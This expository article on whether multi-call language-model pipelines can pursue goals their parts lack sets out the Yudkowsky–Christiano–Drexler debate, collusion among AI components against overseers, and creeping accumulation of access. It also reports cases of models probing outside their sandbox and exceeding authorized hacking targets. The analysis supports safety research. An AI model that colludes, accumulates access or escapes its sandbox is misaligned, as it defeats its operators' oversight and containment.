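# Goal-Directed Behavior in Pipelines of Separate Language-Model Calls

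## How separate model calls are joined into a pipeline, and what a goal of the whole would be

A pipeline of language-model calls is software that makes several separate requests to a language model for one task. One request might split a question into parts, further requests answer the parts, and an ordinary program passes the results between them. Companies use these pipelines for web research, programming and security testing, often because the task involves more text than a model can process in one request.

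Each model call has a limited task and ends once the model has answered, while the system around it may run for hours. This raises the question of whether the whole system can persistently pursue objectives, work around obstacles or acquire resources beyond what any single call was meant to do. The answer matters for AI safety because some proposals rely on splitting large tasks into small ones to keep powerful systems under control.

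### Calls, context and agents

The basic unit of a pipeline is the call, a single request that sends text to a language model and gets text back. By default the model retains nothing afterwards. According to the developer documentation for Anthropic's Claude models, programmers need to send the full history of a conversation with every new message. Anything that should outlast a call has to go into a file, a database or the text of a later call.

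The context is all the text the model can draw on during one call. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier messages, documents, tool descriptions, tool results and the answer the model is writing. Every model has a maximum context size, measured in tokens, which are words or word fragments.

A model can also answer with a command. If the context describes a web search tool, the model can write a search query in a set format. The program that made the call then runs the search, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. A model that runs in such a loop is an agent, so even a single agent consists of many separate calls, connected only by the text that the program carries forward. The loop ends when the task is complete or when it reaches a limit set by the developer, such as a maximum number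 of rounds. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, notes that agents are often simple to build even when they handle sophisticated tasks.

### Three ways of joining calls

In a fixed workflow, the model supplies the content of each step, and code that a programmer wrote in advance determines which step comes next. In Anthropic's example, one call drafts an outline of a document, a check confirms that the outline meets certain criteria, and a later call writes the text. Other workflows route a customer's message to one of several specialized prompts, or run the same task several times and take a vote.

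An orchestrator is a call or agent that chooses the steps itself. It splits the task, hands the pieces to workers (often called subagents) and combines their results. Developers use this arrangement when they cannot predict what the pieces will be. In programming, for instance, the number of files to change depends on the request.

A swarm is a group of agents that share a channel and coordinate without a fixed chain of command. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each, and a shared forum to post in. They asked the agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and to review one another's findings. A separate agent judged whether each finding was new and valid. The agents built their own tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw.

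With Claude Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. However, about half of the swarm's findings were outside the directories that the researchers had assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, the two methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw.

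### One question through an orchestrator and its workers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes in detail Claude's Research feature, an orchestrator-worker system. The blogger ArthurChiao reproduces the prompt that the orchestrator, or lead agent, received at the time. Both sources use the semiconductor shortage as an example of a topic to delegate, and a user's question about it can illustrate the whole process.

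The context of the lead agent's first call contains the user's question, the agent's standing instructions and descriptions of its tools. The agent is instructed to classify the question as one that needs several perspectives on a single issue, one that divides into independent parts, or one that needs only a simple lookup. The classification guides the number of workers: one for a simple question, three for most others, and more than 20 only if strictly necessary.

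The lead agent then saves its plan to external memory, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens and the plan could otherwise be lost mid-run.

Next, the lead agent writes an assignment for each worker. In early versions of the system these were short, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then explored the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic therefore required every assignment to contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. In the prompt's example assignment for the chip question, which is a long paragraph, the worker is told to start with recent quarterly reports from manufacturers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, look for industry forecasts, and check the progress of government subsidy programs. The worker should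 then compile a dense report on current bottlenecks, planned factories and predictions of when supply will meet demand.

A worker's context begins with its standing instructions and this assignment, and includes only what the lead agent chose to pass on about the user's question. The worker sets itself a budget of tool calls, under five for a simple lookup and about ten for a hard question, then repeatedly searches, judges the results and identifies gaps. Meanwhile, the lead agent cannot redirect it, and the workers cannot coordinate with one another. The worker stops after returning its findings, and the finished report never enters its context.

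The lead agent waits until every worker in the batch has finished. It receives their condensed findings, without the full record of their searches, and decides whether to start more workers or change its strategy. Once it has enough material, it writes the report. A final agent then uses the source documents to add citations to the report, a task the lead agent's instructions explicitly exclude.

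No single context ever holds the entire run. Other developers have also made this separation the default. In *Deep Agent*, a design from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a worker starts with only its task prompt and returns only a summary to the agent that started it.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with workers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent and its workers succeeded by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

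A single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The multi-agent system therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, so part of the 90.2% improvement may come from the extra tokens rather than the division of labor. Anthropic's analysis supports this explanation, since token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Anthropic also considered the design a poor fit for tasks in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and expected it to help less with programming than with research.

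The parts of such systems have grown more capable. Early examples such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI (both 2023) wrapped a loop around single short calls. Anthropic's 2024 guide still classified the orchestrator with workers as a kind of workflow, but in the Research feature of June 2025 the workers were agents with tools and loops of their own. *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026), a talk to programmers, described a shift within six months from working with one assistant to managing a team of agents. In current versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a worker can start further workers and keep a memory directory that persists across conversations, according to Anthropic's documentation. A worker may now plan, fail and try again many times before it reports. Persistent behavior can therefore occur inside one part of a pipeline, which makes it harder to attribute such behavior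 to the whole.

### Three signs, and four places where an objective can sit

A system is goal-directed if it acts to bring about an outcome even as circumstances change. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they have to infer it from behavior. Three signs are particularly relevant to pipelines.

Persistence means continuing toward the same outcome after interruptions, failed steps or the replacement of one call by another. Because a call retains nothing, the objective has to be kept outside it, for example in a saved plan, a shared forum or a rule in the program.

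Working around an obstacle means trying a different way to reach the same outcome when the first way is blocked. An agent does this if it switches to another database because its search tool has broken down, but an agent that repeats a failed search is only persisting.

Acquiring resources means gathering useful means that the assignment did not supply. These could include money, computing time, passwords, permissions or additional workers.

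None of these signs is unusual in a working product. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide to designing such systems, lists recovery from errors and "persistence toward goal completion" among the strengths of agents. The signs can also result from malfunction. Early versions of the Research feature started 50 workers for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, which resembles both resource acquisition and persistence. Anthropic attributed the excess to agents' difficulty in judging how much effort a task deserves, and addressed it by writing explicit limits into the prompts. To interpret any of the signs, an observer also has to ask where the objective is located, and there are four candidates.

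The user's instruction is the most obvious explanation for a system's persistence. If a user asks for a complete list of board members and the system keeps searching until the list is complete, the request explains why it kept searching. The request also explains steps that the user never mentioned but that the goal requires, such as finding a second source after the first has failed.

An objective can also belong to a single call. The worker on the chip question, for example, has the objective of reporting on that part of the topic. A call might also pursue an objective that nobody assigned, because of tendencies the model acquired in training. In either case, an observer could in principle find the objective by examining that call alone.

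The third place is the program that joins the calls. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs several teams of agents on the same task at once, each a copy of an existing design named Magentic-One. When a team fails with plan *p*, a central manager adds the plan and the log of the attempt to a memory *M*. It then generates a new plan, *p′* = π(*q*, *M*), where *q* is the user's task and π is the step that writes plans, and the team tries again. Each planning step takes in the task and a list of past failures and produces one plan. The surrounding program makes the team try again after a failure, and it would do so even if the model had no tendency to persist.

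Finally, an objective could lie in the system's joint behavior. Here, a "goal of the whole" means an outcome that this behavior tends toward, although nobody gave it to any single call and no call states it as its own aim. Suppose that each worker in a company's system requests slightly more access than it needs. The orchestrator approves the requests because the resulting reports are better, and a shared memory records each approval as a precedent. Over time the system accumulates access that no assignment mentions. If an administrator withdrew a permission and the system regained equivalent access by another route, without any call aiming to do so, a goal of the whole would be a serious explanation. If the accumulation stopped instead, it would look more like a side effect.

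Unplanned behavior alone is much weaker evidence. Anthropic reports "emergent behaviors" in its research system, meaning that a small change to the lead agent can unpredictably change how the workers behave. Its early agents also consistently chose web pages written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic papers, though nobody had asked them to. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped correct this, and Anthropic does not describe the system trying to return to its old sources by other means.

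The possibility that a pipeline as a whole has a goal matters particularly for iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge directly. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person splits a difficult question into easier ones, gives these to several copies of a weak but trusted model, and combines the answers. The person and the copies together can answer harder questions than either could alone. Developers then train a new model to imitate this combined system's answers, give the person copies of the new model, and repeat the process with harder questions.

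One round of this resembles the Research feature, except that a person replaces the lead agent and a training step is added at the end. The hopes are that a system built from many small, trusted steps will itself be trustworthy, and that training will preserve this property from one round to the next. A goal of the whole system would undermine the first hope, because each answer could pass inspection while the combination tended toward an outcome nobody had chosen. The training step could then transfer that tendency into a single model, and the next round would use many copies of it.

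## Yudkowsky, Christiano and Drexler on whether a whole can have goals that its parts lack

The argument over whether a whole can have goals that its parts lack is older than pipelines of language-model calls. It began with proposals for future AI systems, when people disagreed about what happens if many limited pieces of thinking combine into a far more capable system. On the emergence view, a capable enough system comes to pursue outcomes, whatever its parts are like, while on the bounded-task view, a system made of narrow, bounded tasks has limited goals that people can inspect.

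Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, holds the emergence view. In 2018 he wrote his objections to Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, and Christiano answered them point by point. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, gives the fullest statement of the bounded-task view in his book-length report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Christiano's proposal also builds capability out of small tasks, but he and Drexler have different reasons for trusting the result.

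### Yudkowsky's argument: a whole that understands what its parts do not

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what a large amplified system would look like before the training step compresses it into one model. Christiano described people who each live for a single day, pass messages to one another and never see the whole picture. Yudkowsky compared this to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room containing them produces sensible answers in Chinese. Searle concluded that the room does not understand Chinese because the person does not. Yudkowsky concluded instead that the room as a whole may well understand Chinese, and that if it does, the person inside has no influence over its answers and could not even use it to order a dish they like.

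Yudkowsky did not number his steps, but his case comes to this:

1. A whole can lack a property that all of its parts have. Alignment, which here means acting as the people in charge would want, is such a property.
2. An agent's good intentions affect only what the agent understands.
3. If a system solves problems far beyond the ability of its parts, its joint workings contain an understanding that no part has.
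4. The good intentions of the parts therefore do not govern what the system does with that understanding.
5. Solving hard problems requires a search through possible plans that keeps the ones expected to bring about some outcome.
6. A strong search finds plans that pass the available test but also have effects nobody tested for. Some plans pass by influencing whoever does the testing.
7. Unless something else prevents it, a capable whole made of well-meaning parts will therefore pursue outcomes that no part chose.

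Yudkowsky illustrated the gap in understanding with Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes. He picked it because no everyday metaphor would take a beginner to a working design. Suppose each worker starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can master algebra by evening. Yudkowsky could not see how any number of such workers would invent the method, unless they were in effect operating a machine they did not understand. Letting them break the machine's rules would not help, because they would not know which violations would prevent harm.

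In current pipelines, the gap in understanding is narrower than Yudkowsky assumed in 2018, and it concerns what the system is doing more than the subject it is working on. A worker in Claude's Research feature, for example, runs a model that can already do calculus but lacks information about the rest of the run. An orchestrator can supply some of that information by passing on more text, within the limits of the worker's context.

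The argument depends mostly on the claim about search, since without that claim it shows only that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. AI safety researchers call a system consequentialist if it chooses actions by their predicted outcomes. Yudkowsky thinks consequentialism in this sense is pervasive in hard problem-solving. Almost all possible plans for a difficult project fail, so a system that reliably finds the few that work has to sort plans by their results somewhere, even if no component is labeled "planner". His main precedent is natural selection, which sorted genes by reproductive success without any foresight and produced humans, who plan ahead and want many things besides reproduction.

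If there were enough one-day workers, their messages might likewise amount to a search for whatever output the workers would approve. Yudkowsky expected a search much more capable than its judges to find ways to manipulate them.

He also pointed out that checking a program's results is much easier than checking that the program does nothing else. A developer can test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, and in how many moves, but that test would not reveal whether the program also switches the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile phone signals.

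In a 2025 report on the risks of interacting AI systems, Lewis Hammond and colleagues use "emergent agency" for cases in which a collection of agents has goals or capabilities that its members lack. A group can gain a new capability without gaining a new goal, as when a lead agent and its workers complete a research task that a single agent cannot. Yudkowsky's premise about understanding concerns capability, and he needs the premise about search to get from capability to a goal.

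### Christiano's replies: harm comes from selection for the wrong thing

Christiano agreed that aligned parts can form a misaligned whole, and said that his proposal had never assumed otherwise. In his account, a system becomes misaligned only if some process inside it selects for the wrong thing. His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing one, and repeat.

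This property seems more likely than good intentions to survive when agents are combined, because a developer can examine what each way of combining them selects for. It still does not carry over automatically. A search through plans can arise from steps that do no searching themselves, just as enough comparisons of two numbers, made in the right order, can sort a list that no single comparison could. Christiano accepted this too. He wrote that if agents with good intentions end up running a harmful search, the proposal is left with the problem it started with.

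Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagreed about whether people can split difficult thinking into small pieces at all. Christiano believed that humans, even if each had only a short time, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. Yudkowsky granted that a civilization of long-lived Christianos might do well. But Christiano's training method limited each simulated person to about a day, because nobody could collect enough examples of people working for a month. The first agents would also be less capable than an average human. Yudkowsky doubted that any number of people with an IQ of 90 and one day to live would invent the wheel. Christiano proposed finding simple tasks on which they expected different results, then running the experiment.

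Yudkowsky next objected to the training step. He argued that imitating someone exactly can be harder than outperforming them. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to imitate one. He concluded that a model able to imitate the workers faithfully, even in a strange bureaucracy, would already be powerful enough to be dangerous. Christiano replied that he was not counting on perfect imitation. He expected imperfect copies to make mistakes throughout, and he wanted a design in which these mistakes reduce competence without introducing harmful selection.

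Christiano had made a related point in a 2017 exchange. He argued that before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199 and use it as the overseer. The gap between the overseer and the new system then stays small, and each round of training has to preserve alignment, as in a mathematical induction. Buck Shlegeris, guessing at Yudkowsky's answer, suggested that any learner able to complete even the first round would already be powerful enough to develop its own aims. Christiano responded that the first round needed only an AI similar to existing ones, so anyone who held this objection should be able to say what those systems would fail to do.

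On the Rubik's Cube problem, Christiano agreed that inspecting a finished product is not enough, and he proposed two further checks. One is an overseer that is more capable than the system under review and can see its internal workings, so that it can tell when an action serves a hidden purpose. The other is methods for finding, in advance, the situations in which a system would behave badly. He called both problems hard and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

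Christiano's confidence that a whole can keep its overseer's intent therefore depends on a reviewer who is more capable than each worker and knows why the worker produced its output. It is not enough for the reviewer to read each output and find nothing wrong.

### Drexler's services, and why a collection need not be an agent

Drexler argued that developers can supply the translations, designs and proofs people want without building one agent that does everything. In his model, general ability comes from a large collection of AI services, including services that develop new ones. Each service is built "to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

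Drexler's standard example is translation. A translation system turns one text into another and then stops. Knowing more history, chemistry and psychology would help it translate better, but would not expand its task. Drexler concluded that even very high ability does not by itself give a system goals beyond its task.

Drexler argued that optimizing a system for one task limits what it can do elsewhere, just as a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers. This was his answer to the objection that powerful optimization makes a system more dangerous. If developers also optimize for less computing time and fewer unwanted side effects, further optimization removes activity that does not serve the task. His argument requires developers to include these aims and to limit the objective in space, time and scope.

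Drexler used the same conditions against a well-known argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom held that a wide range of final goals would give an agent reason to preserve itself, protect its goals, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. Drexler recalled an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which the goal of playing the best possible game of chess leads to turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. Drexler thought such reasoning applies to goals that concern the future and have indefinite scope. A system that only has to translate a sentence gains nothing from acquiring a data center, and any effort it spent planning to acquire one would be wasted.

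Some safety researchers had assumed that a group of rational agents amounts to one larger rational agent. They relied on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's proof that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single numerical scale, its utility function. Drexler pointed out that meeting the theorem's conditions means very little. An agent that does nothing meets them, and so does an agent that acts only once, because it has no chance to be inconsistent. There is also no standard way to add up the utility functions of several agents. Game theory includes cases in which rational agents settle on an outcome even though another would be better for some of them and worse for none. A client can also consult one service and then its competitor, which would be impossible if the two were one entity.

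These points refute the claim that a group of agents must be a single agent. They do not show that any particular group is not one, and Drexler did not claim that they do. He wrote that services could combine into a unified agent, that evolution had built powerful agents out of simpler systems, and that harmful interactions among services would probably be routine. He also saw "no bright line between agents and non-agents" and called for research into how services that depend on one another might come to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

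Drexler conceded that society as a whole tends toward Bostrom's subgoals, even if no participant plans this. People keep using software that provides value, competing companies improve their technology, and useful services earn resources. Drexler called these tendencies tropisms, a word biologists use for growth toward light or water. He thought it was a mistake to attribute them to the will of a superintelligent agent, much as it would be a mistake to attribute a will to an ecosystem.

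Some tropisms (tendencies like a plant's growth toward light) would count as goals of the whole, so Drexler and Yudkowsky are closer on this point than their conclusions suggest. They disagree about whether such a tendency can involve planning ahead, for example by looking for another way to reach the same result when the first is blocked, which a plant does not do.

### Would the parts work together against their overseers?

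Drexler's safeguards depend on services that check one another, and Yudkowsky doubted that these checks would work. He argued that if twenty systems far more intelligent than humans can all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, they will find a way to cooperate. People should not, in his view, expect to design a situation that stops them. Each system could model how the others reason, then cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return.

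Drexler had already listed conditions that make collusion easier: few participants, a plot that can succeed without everyone's cooperation, similar histories and objectives, repeated decisions that all can observe, and common knowledge of these facts. He argued that developers have practical reasons to create the opposite conditions. They want several different systems to propose answers and several others to find faults, and any one critic can expose a deception. A fixed model with no memory of earlier problems also has no chance to negotiate. An updated version, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025), adds free communication between participants to this list.

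When Drexler and Yudkowsky debated this, Drexler said that dismissing a promising approach would require something close to a theorem. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof either way. He could believe that relatively weak systems would fail to cooperate, but he questioned how anyone could use them to protect the world from stronger systems arriving months later. Drexler answered that systems with limited time and resources could still be excellent at engineering design, strategic planning and adversarial testing, and that people could use them to build strong defenses first.

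Actual systems meet Drexler's conditions to very different degrees. The workers in Claude's Research feature are isolated from one another, while the agents in Anthropic's bug-hunting swarm were similar and could communicate freely, two conditions that favor collusion. Drexler's argument for safety therefore applies much less well to a swarm of identical agents than to a set of separate services, although nobody reported collusion in the bug-hunting experiment.

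Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, argued that developers who split a capable system into services either lose what makes it intelligent or end up with a general intelligence inside one of the services, along with the whole alignment problem. Language models have made this objection more pressing, because one general model can now translate, program, plan and criticize, and the calls in a pipeline often run copies of it. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated, but he thought his overall picture of AI development still fitted well. He later incorporated general models into that picture in a June 2025 essay, listed in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, which treats being a generalist as one more specialized role.

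### Drexler's position in 2025 and 2026

In his recent writing, Drexler puts more weight on how AI systems are made. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) contrasts biological evolution with the training of AI models. Evolution shaped animals to survive, because those that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants. Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, not to help any particular system survive. Drexler therefore expects "responsive agency" by default, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or role.

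This is his answer to Yudkowsky's use of evolution as a precedent, and it has some force. Evolution selected organisms that had to keep themselves alive, whereas developers select models that do what users want. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only strong selection for some result, which need not be survival. A system selected this way might acquire aims that nobody specified, as humans did.

In a note to the same essay, Drexler listed several ways goal-directed or self-preserving behavior can still arise. Models may learn it from human writing or through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. An architecture may maintain a goal over time. He also listed economic pressure on combinations of AI and companies, with the warning "beware!". He called the result contingent agency because it depends on particular conditions that developers and governments can change. In a pipeline,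 a saved plan that every new call has to read is a way of maintaining a goal, and a company that keeps whichever pipeline earns the most money applies economic selection to the whole pipeline.

Drexler recommends organizing AI systems the way institutions organize large projects. He separates four jobs: competing models propose plans, humans choose among them with AI advice, specialized agents carry out the parts within a budget and schedule, and other systems monitor the work and report to humans. He writes that this arrangement addresses some failures, reduces others and leaves some untouched.

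In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later overview of his essays, Drexler took the spread of multi-component systems and orchestration as support for his view. He wrote that "agentic" workflows organize behavior around tasks and do not amount to the autonomous pursuit of goals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter issue *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) that Drexler had realized before ChatGPT that people would first meet truly powerful AI as a set of interacting services and not as one independent agent.

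Drexler predicted the structure of these systems well. But the structure alone doesn't show what goals they will pursue, since Yudkowsky's argument is also about systems made of many parts. Current orchestrators have also moved away from the arrangement Drexler recommends. The lead agent in Claude's Research feature proposes, chooses and monitors. Drexler would keep these three jobs separate and reserve one of them for humans.

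### Does a hard problem require the whole to choose by outcomes?

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the claim that hard problems require a search over outcomes, and Drexler's own designs confirm part of that claim. Drexler described an AI system for engineering design in which one component turns a conversation into a rough concept and another turns the concept into formal specifications. The core of the system then searches over outcomes by generating candidate designs, simulating them and scoring the results. Drexler claims that the scoring covers only the design, and that no component has the task of improving itself or of steering the world in general.

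He made the difference precise for systems that give advice. Let V(a) be the expected value of the result if a client follows advice a, and let p(a) be the probability that the client follows it. If ignoring the advice is worth nothing, an adviser that aims for results in the world picks the advice with the highest p(a) × V(a). Suppose plan A is worth 10 and has a 30% chance of acceptance, while plan B is worth 6 and has a 90% chance. Plan A scores 3 and plan B scores 5.4, so the adviser recommends plan B, the worse plan. It would also gain by misleading the client about either plan, since that could raise p(a).

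Drexler proposed scoring advice on V(a) alone, the value of the result given that the client accepts. Plan A then scores highest, and the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client. Both advisers choose by outcomes, but only the first has a reason to influence the client's decision. Drexler noted that the advice is only as good as the system's assessment of each plan, so a plan with a harmful side effect can still score well. He also noted that competition between developers may favor advisers that tell clients what they want to hear.

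The same distinction applies to pipelines. The manager program built by Zhang and colleagues keeps producing new plans until a team completes the task, so it selects plans by the actual results of the whole team. It has no objective beyond that one task. This kind of selection is therefore easy to build and can remain limited.

Human organizations provide further evidence that limited parts can do great things together, and also that the whole can acquire aims of its own. Drexler observed that people have sent spacecraft to the Moon although no one person understood everything involved, which counts against Yudkowsky's doubts about splitting up difficult work. But space agencies also choose plans by their results, revise them after failures, and seek funding for the next year. Drexler accepted that societies and organizations may be drawn toward goals such as acquiring resources.

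Yudkowsky is probably right that solving hard problems requires choosing by outcomes somewhere, and that in a long project some of this choosing happens above the level of the individual task. He has not established that the choosing must have unlimited scope. That depends on whether limits on time, budget and subject still hold under strong search, and Drexler's case on this point is also incomplete. His limits work if developers can state a task so that its best solution has no harmful side effects, and the Rubik's Cube example was meant to show that this is difficult.

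### Does approval of each step carry over to the sum?

In the earlier example, each worker requests slightly more access than it needs. Suppose a reviewer approves any request that exceeds the need by up to one unit. This rule limits the excess in each request but not the total, so after 10,000 approvals the system could hold 10,000 unneeded units even though every approval followed the rule.

The size of the total depends on what causes the errors. If workers misjudge their needs at random, asking for too little as often as too much, most errors cancel out. For independent errors of one unit each, the typical total grows with the square root of the number of requests, so it would be about 100 units after 10,000 requests. If something favors errors in one direction, as the better reports did in that example, the total can approach 10,000 units.

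This supports Christiano's claim that harm comes from selection for the wrong thing, since random mistakes alone rarely add up in a consistent direction. It also shows why reviewing steps one at a time is not enough, because a single request looks the same whether its excess is random or part of a pattern. To tell the difference, the reviewer needs a running total or some knowledge of why the worker made the request.

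Repeated rounds of amplification raise a similar problem. If each round is certain to preserve alignment, any number of rounds will preserve it. If each round has an independent 1% chance of failure and nothing repairs earlier failures, the chance that alignment survives 50 rounds is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Christiano's inductive argument therefore needs either very reliable rounds or a way for later overseers to correct earlier mistakes.

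Drexler relies less on approval of individual steps. He argued that trustworthiness can emerge from a well-designed set of proposers, critics and monitors even if no single member is reliable. That seems right for errors that the critics can detect independently. If all the members run the same model, however, they may share blind spots, in which case adding more of them will help less than it would if their errors were independent.

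This claim is also in tension with confidence about limited tasks. If the arrangement of a system's parts can make it more trustworthy than the parts themselves, a different arrangement can make it less trustworthy. Both views therefore imply that the connections between calls need inspection as well as the calls themselves.

### What each view predicts about real pipelines

If the emergence view is correct, whole pipelines should show goal-directed behavior more often as models improve and tasks grow longer. This behavior should appear even when each call passes inspection, and it should persist when workers are replaced or permissions are withdrawn. It should be strongest where developers select entire pipelines by their final results, because that is the kind of search Yudkowsky had in mind.

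Yudkowsky makes no firm prediction about weak systems, so a well-behaved pipeline today is only modest evidence against his argument. As Christiano complains, a view about sufficiently capable systems is hard to test unless its supporters say how capable a system must be. Models have improved a great deal since 2018, so each year without a pipeline pursuing goals its parts lack should still be some evidence against the argument, provided that researchers are looking for this behavior in demanding tasks.

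If the bounded-task view is correct, most pipelines should stop when their assignments and budgets run out, and charging a system for the resources it uses should reduce any excess. Drexler expected some strange interactions, so a single odd incident does not refute him. But if a system does behave like an agent with its own aims, investigators should be able to trace the behavior to a particular condition, such as an open-ended instruction to make money, a persistent record of the goal, or many similar agents sharing an unrestricted channel, and removing that condition should end the behavior.

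Christiano's position implies that joining calls together should be fairly safe as long as nothing in the arrangement selects for a harmful result, and that the risk should rise when developers train the joined system on outcomes its overseers cannot properly judge. Two pipelines with identical prompts, tools and connections could then behave differently if only one had received such training.

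## Two views that place the goal in the trained model or in the instructions

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Drexler all had in mind systems whose parts have small, local aims. On two other views, today's pipelines may not be systems of that kind. The model view is that any goal-directedness was already in the trained model that each call runs. The instruction view is that the goal comes from the user's request, which the pipeline only repeats, and that ordinary code supplies the persistence. If either view is right, we can learn little from present pipelines about wholes made of parts without goals.

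### How training makes a worker persistent

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then improve it by reinforcement learning. To train an agent, they collect tasks whose results can be graded, give the model tools such as a web browser, and let it attempt each task many times. A program or another model grades the results. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the better attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats.

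OpenAI built its web-research agent this way. According to the company's safety document *Deep research*, a grading model compared the agent's answers with known solutions or, for open-ended tasks, with a list of criteria. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* reports that the agent learned to plan a search in several steps and to backtrack when necessary. Casey Chu, who worked on a later OpenAI agent, said in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* that the model learns by experiment when to use each tool, without being told by the developers.

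Grading only the result rewards persistence, even if no developer intends it. Suppose each way of solving a task has an independent 20% chance of working. An agent that gives up after one failure succeeds 20% of the time, while an agent that tries up to ten ways succeeds about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). Training will favor trying again. It will also favor getting around a restriction when that improves the result and the grader does not penalize the method.

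Some models are now trained specifically for long tasks. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent trained first on sections of very long runs, then by reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from November 2025, to continue a task after its context fills up, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max*. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), small models learned to use files as memory by being rewarded for completing tasks. One with 4 billion parameters became competitive with a 35-billion-parameter model on two tests of programming and machine-learning work. Each call still begins with no memory of its own, but the model may have learned to leave notes and look for them.

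A worker in a 2026 pipeline can therefore be a capable agent in its own right. *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025) trains single agents to plan their own research and expects others to use them as ready-made subagents in larger systems.

In 2026, OpenAI internally used a model trained for long-running tasks. When a restriction blocked OpenAI's earlier models, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) attributes both the model's usefulness and its unwanted actions to this persistence.

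None of this shows that the model carries one fixed aim from task to task. The training described here rewards finishing whatever task the context sets, which is close to what Drexler calls responsive agency. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that reinforcement learning on long tasks will turn models into consequentialists with a motive to seek power. It still describes current models as largely imitators of text.

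### What follows if the goal is in the model

Let *b*(*m* | *p*, *h*) be the probability that model *b* writes message *m* when its context contains the role instructions *p* and the history *h*. If every member of a team runs the same model, *b* is the same at every step, and the wiring determines which *p* and *h* it receives. If *b* tends to continue a task until it is finished in almost any context, rewiring the team should change little, while replacing *b* should change every step. A single agent on a long run should also behave much like a team, since both use the same *b*.

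*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves a precise version of the claim about single agents. If one model plays all the roles in turn within a single conversation, following the same rule for who goes next, every possible transcript has exactly the same probability as it would with separate agents. This holds provided that tools respond predictably, the rule depends only on the visible history and the tool results, and both setups share any randomness in the model's answers. The proof is that both setups give the same model the same input at each step, so their transcripts never differ.

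In the accompanying experiments, a single agent running GPT-4o mini scored within four points of the team on six public tests of programming, mathematics and question answering. On MBPP, a programming test, the model scored 72.6% with a plain request and 78.8% with the workflow, whether a team or one agent carried it out. The gain came from the order of the steps and the instructions for each one, which the single agent had copied from the team.

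The proof also assumes that a team member sees the same history as the single agent. In Claude's Research feature, a worker sees only its own assignment and search results. A single agent could reproduce that run only if a program hid most of the conversation from it at each step, which would recreate the original pipeline. Under the model view, then, one agent and a team should behave much alike only when both see the same information.

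OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rare comparison between replacing a model and changing the system around it. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a failure rate of 22.0% on an internal safety test of computer use. Replacing it with GPT-6 Astra reduced the rate to 2.4%, while keeping it and adding AutoReview, a separate step that can refuse an action, reduced the rate to 4.3%. Replacing the model helped more, as the model view predicts, but adding AutoReview achieved about nine tenths of that improvement.

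A different test gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI ran both models without its production safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks.

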